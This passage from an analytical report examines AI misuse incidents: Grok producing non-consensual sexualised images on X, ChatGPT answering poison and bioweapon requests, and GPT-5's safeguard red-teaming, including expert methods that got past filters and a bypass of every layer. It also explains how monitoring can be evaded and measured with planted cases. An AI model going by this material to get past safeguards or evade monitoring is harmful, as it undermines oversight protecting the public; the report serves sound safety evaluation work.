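Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on earlier detection. These steps repair safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't mention any change to its pre-release tests. It also concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks. The case is weak evidence for that, because this group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and nobody measured what it could have done without Claude.

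### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained an image-editing feature in the second half of December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*. Users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* says that the flood of images began on 31 December and that X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. It cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

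On 12 January 2026 the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, partly to determine whether it had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 26 January the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU.

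Neither regulator has reached a decision. Ofcom's case was still open when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content, including X's duty to assess the risk of it. It has set aside the separate duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, and plans another update before the end of the year. The Commission's investigation was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) on 3 December.

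Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X has produced under that law and found that none assessed Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as low risk. X had therefore identified the harm without assessing the tool people used to cause it. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. If the Commission disagrees, the omission may be lawful, but it would still be a gap in coverage.

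The reports can't show whether X or Grok's developer assessed the image feature privately before releasing it, or what tests they ran. Ofcom may not settle this either, because it is investigating X as a platform.

Assessors could also miss the danger if they assessed the chatbot and the platform separately. A person who wanted to humiliate someone previously needed one program to alter the photograph and another service to publish it. With Grok on X, they could do both with a single message. Testers could have tried this before release with photographs of consenting adults, and required the feature to refuse any request to undress them. Hindsight is less of a concern here than in the espionage case, because ordinary users discovered the misuse within about two weeks without special skill.

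After fixing a feature that was misused, a developer should check every product that shares it. Ofcom (2026) reported on 15 January that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have predated the measures, but a developer that retested only the account on X would have missed the images on Grok.com.

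### Biological requests to ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate" (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it notifies them when it sees a credible danger. Business Today adds that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests. None of these accounts links the conversations to an attack.

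Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's "high" risk level for biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it treated gpt-5-thinking as having reached that level. It called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It listed two main pathways to harm, which were the model helping novices create known biological threats and the model helping experts create and modify them.

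OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, but it is harder to tell whether its assessment covered them. OpenAI had given biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm. One filter checked whether conversations concerned biology, and only those that did went to a second, more careful filter. A question about a chemical poison might never have reached the second filter, though OpenAI also trained and tested its models to refuse help with violent crime.

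In the tests for biological weapons, nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours trying to get past the safeguards through the API. They reported 46 possible methods, three of which produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development. OpenAI said the second filter would have blocked those three. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had more information about the safeguards than someone misusing the model would, found one method that got past every layer. OpenAI was fixing that weakness when it published the system card.

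The published figures also imply that some harmful answers would reach users. On prompts from expert red teamers, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time. The first filter recognised 96 per cent of biology conversations, and the second caught 83.8 per cent of the harmful content in a deliberately difficult test. If these failures are unrelated, the share of such prompts that lead to an unsafe answer reaching the user is:

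0.079 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 1.5%

If 300 people each sent 20 such prompts, about 90 unsafe answers would get through. This is a rough illustration, because the rates come from different test sets, ordinary requests are easier to block, and bans would cut some attempts short. Still, it shows that a few hundred people could get some harmful answers between them without contradicting OpenAI's assessment.

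OpenAI also acknowledged that someone might discover a general way to defeat its safeguards after release. It accepted that risk partly because it expected a serious attempt to take weeks or months, which would give it time to ban the user. The bans the Journal reported are consistent with that plan, but they don't show how many users OpenAI failed to notice.

The press accounts don't make clear which model gave each answer. Some of the summer's conversations may have happened before GPT-5 came out, and others may have used the faster gpt-5-main. OpenAI describes the filters as covering all use of its GPT-5 reasoning models, which don't include gpt-5-main. Without the model and date of each conversation, outsiders can't tell which tests to compare it with.

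OpenAI acted on its assessment at release by switching on the safeguards that its "high" rating required. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. The August system card predates the reported change, so it can't confirm or refute it. If the report is right, a reviewer would need to know what new evidence justified the lower rating. Tests showing that the model was less capable than OpenAI had feared could justify it, but better filters could not, because the rating describes what the model can do without them.

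### When to reassess without an incident

Some changes should reopen the assessment before anyone comes to harm.

| Change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A new tool or memory | What the system can now contribute at each step of each pathway |
| Wider access | Who the misusers might be, and how many attempts they could make |
| A changed safeguard | The safeguard tests, on the version that customers will use |
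| A new kind of misuse in monitoring | Whether the list includes it, and whether any test covers its bottleneck |

Wider access includes a free version, a launch in another country or an API for outside programmers. GPT-5 was the first model with a "high" biology rating that OpenAI released through its API. OpenAI red-teamed the API separately and gave customers a way to tell it which of their users made each request, so that it could act against one person misusing the model without cutting off the whole customer.

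OpenAI was less thorough with the filters. It reused test results from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, because the filters on both products used the same models. But a filter's accuracy depends partly on the text it checks, and a new model may phrase a harmful answer differently. OpenAI's red teams worked with a prototype of the monitoring system switched on, which reduces this concern but doesn't give a new figure for how much the filters miss.

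British law requires platforms to update their risk assessments before any "significant" change, so the need for an update depends on what counts as significant. A developer could count a change as significant if it alters any entry in the list of pathways or the coverage table. Adding memory to the fraudsters' assistant would qualify, because the assistant could then track what each victim had said over several weeks.

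Small changes can add up. If ten updates each raise a misuser's chance of success by 8 per cent, the chance more than doubles (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16), even if no single update looks important. The developer should also reassess at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, and compare the current system with the one it last assessed in full.

The developer can decide in advance what misuse found in monitoring will lead it to revisit its list of misuse pathways. It might reopen the list when three unrelated users in a month follow an unlisted pathway, or when one user does so and the possible harm is severe. Setting the number beforehand makes it harder to dismiss each case as a one-off.

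### When detected misuse falls

If a developer detects 300 cases of fraud in one quarter and 150 in the next, the count alone can't show whether fraud halved or fraudsters learned to avoid detection.

Planted test cases can help to separate the two explanations. People working for the developer open ordinary-looking accounts and imitate misuse, without telling the staff who run the monitoring. The developer then works out what share of these accounts the monitoring catches, and divides the number of real cases detected by that share to estimate the true total. The numbers here are invented:

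| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases detected | 300 | 150 |
| Planted cases caught | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Share caught | 30% | 15% |
| Estimated real cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Detection has clearly become worse. The best estimate is that fraud has not changed, but this is less certain because, with 200 planted cases a quarter, the true amount could have fallen by about a third or risen by about half. More planted cases would narrow the range.

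OpenAI used a similar method to get its figure of 83.8 per cent for its second filter, measuring how many known harmful examples the filter caught from a prepared collection. Planting cases among real customers also tests whether an alert reaches a reviewer, whether the reviewer recognises the problem, and how long a ban takes.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real misuse. If the team that built the filters also writes the cases, the filters will probably catch too many of them, and the developer will underestimate real misuse. Outside investigators can write some of the cases, based on recent incidents. One case could imitate the espionage campaign by dividing a harmless practice attack among several accounts, to test whether monitoring connects them. The developer should keep some cases the same each quarter so that the results are comparable,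 and replace the rest as misusers change their methods. It should also calculate the share caught separately for each kind of misuse, because good detection of clumsy fraud could hide poor detection of careful intruders.

When testers plant cases, a few people outside the monitoring team must know which accounts are fake, so that nobody reports an invented fraudster to the police or counts the case as real misuse. For biological weapons, testers should use requests that trigger the same monitoring without producing dangerous instructions.

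If the share of planted cases caught stays level while real detections fall, the kinds of misuse those cases imitate have probably declined on that product. The misusers may have moved to another company's system or to a method that none of the planted cases imitates.
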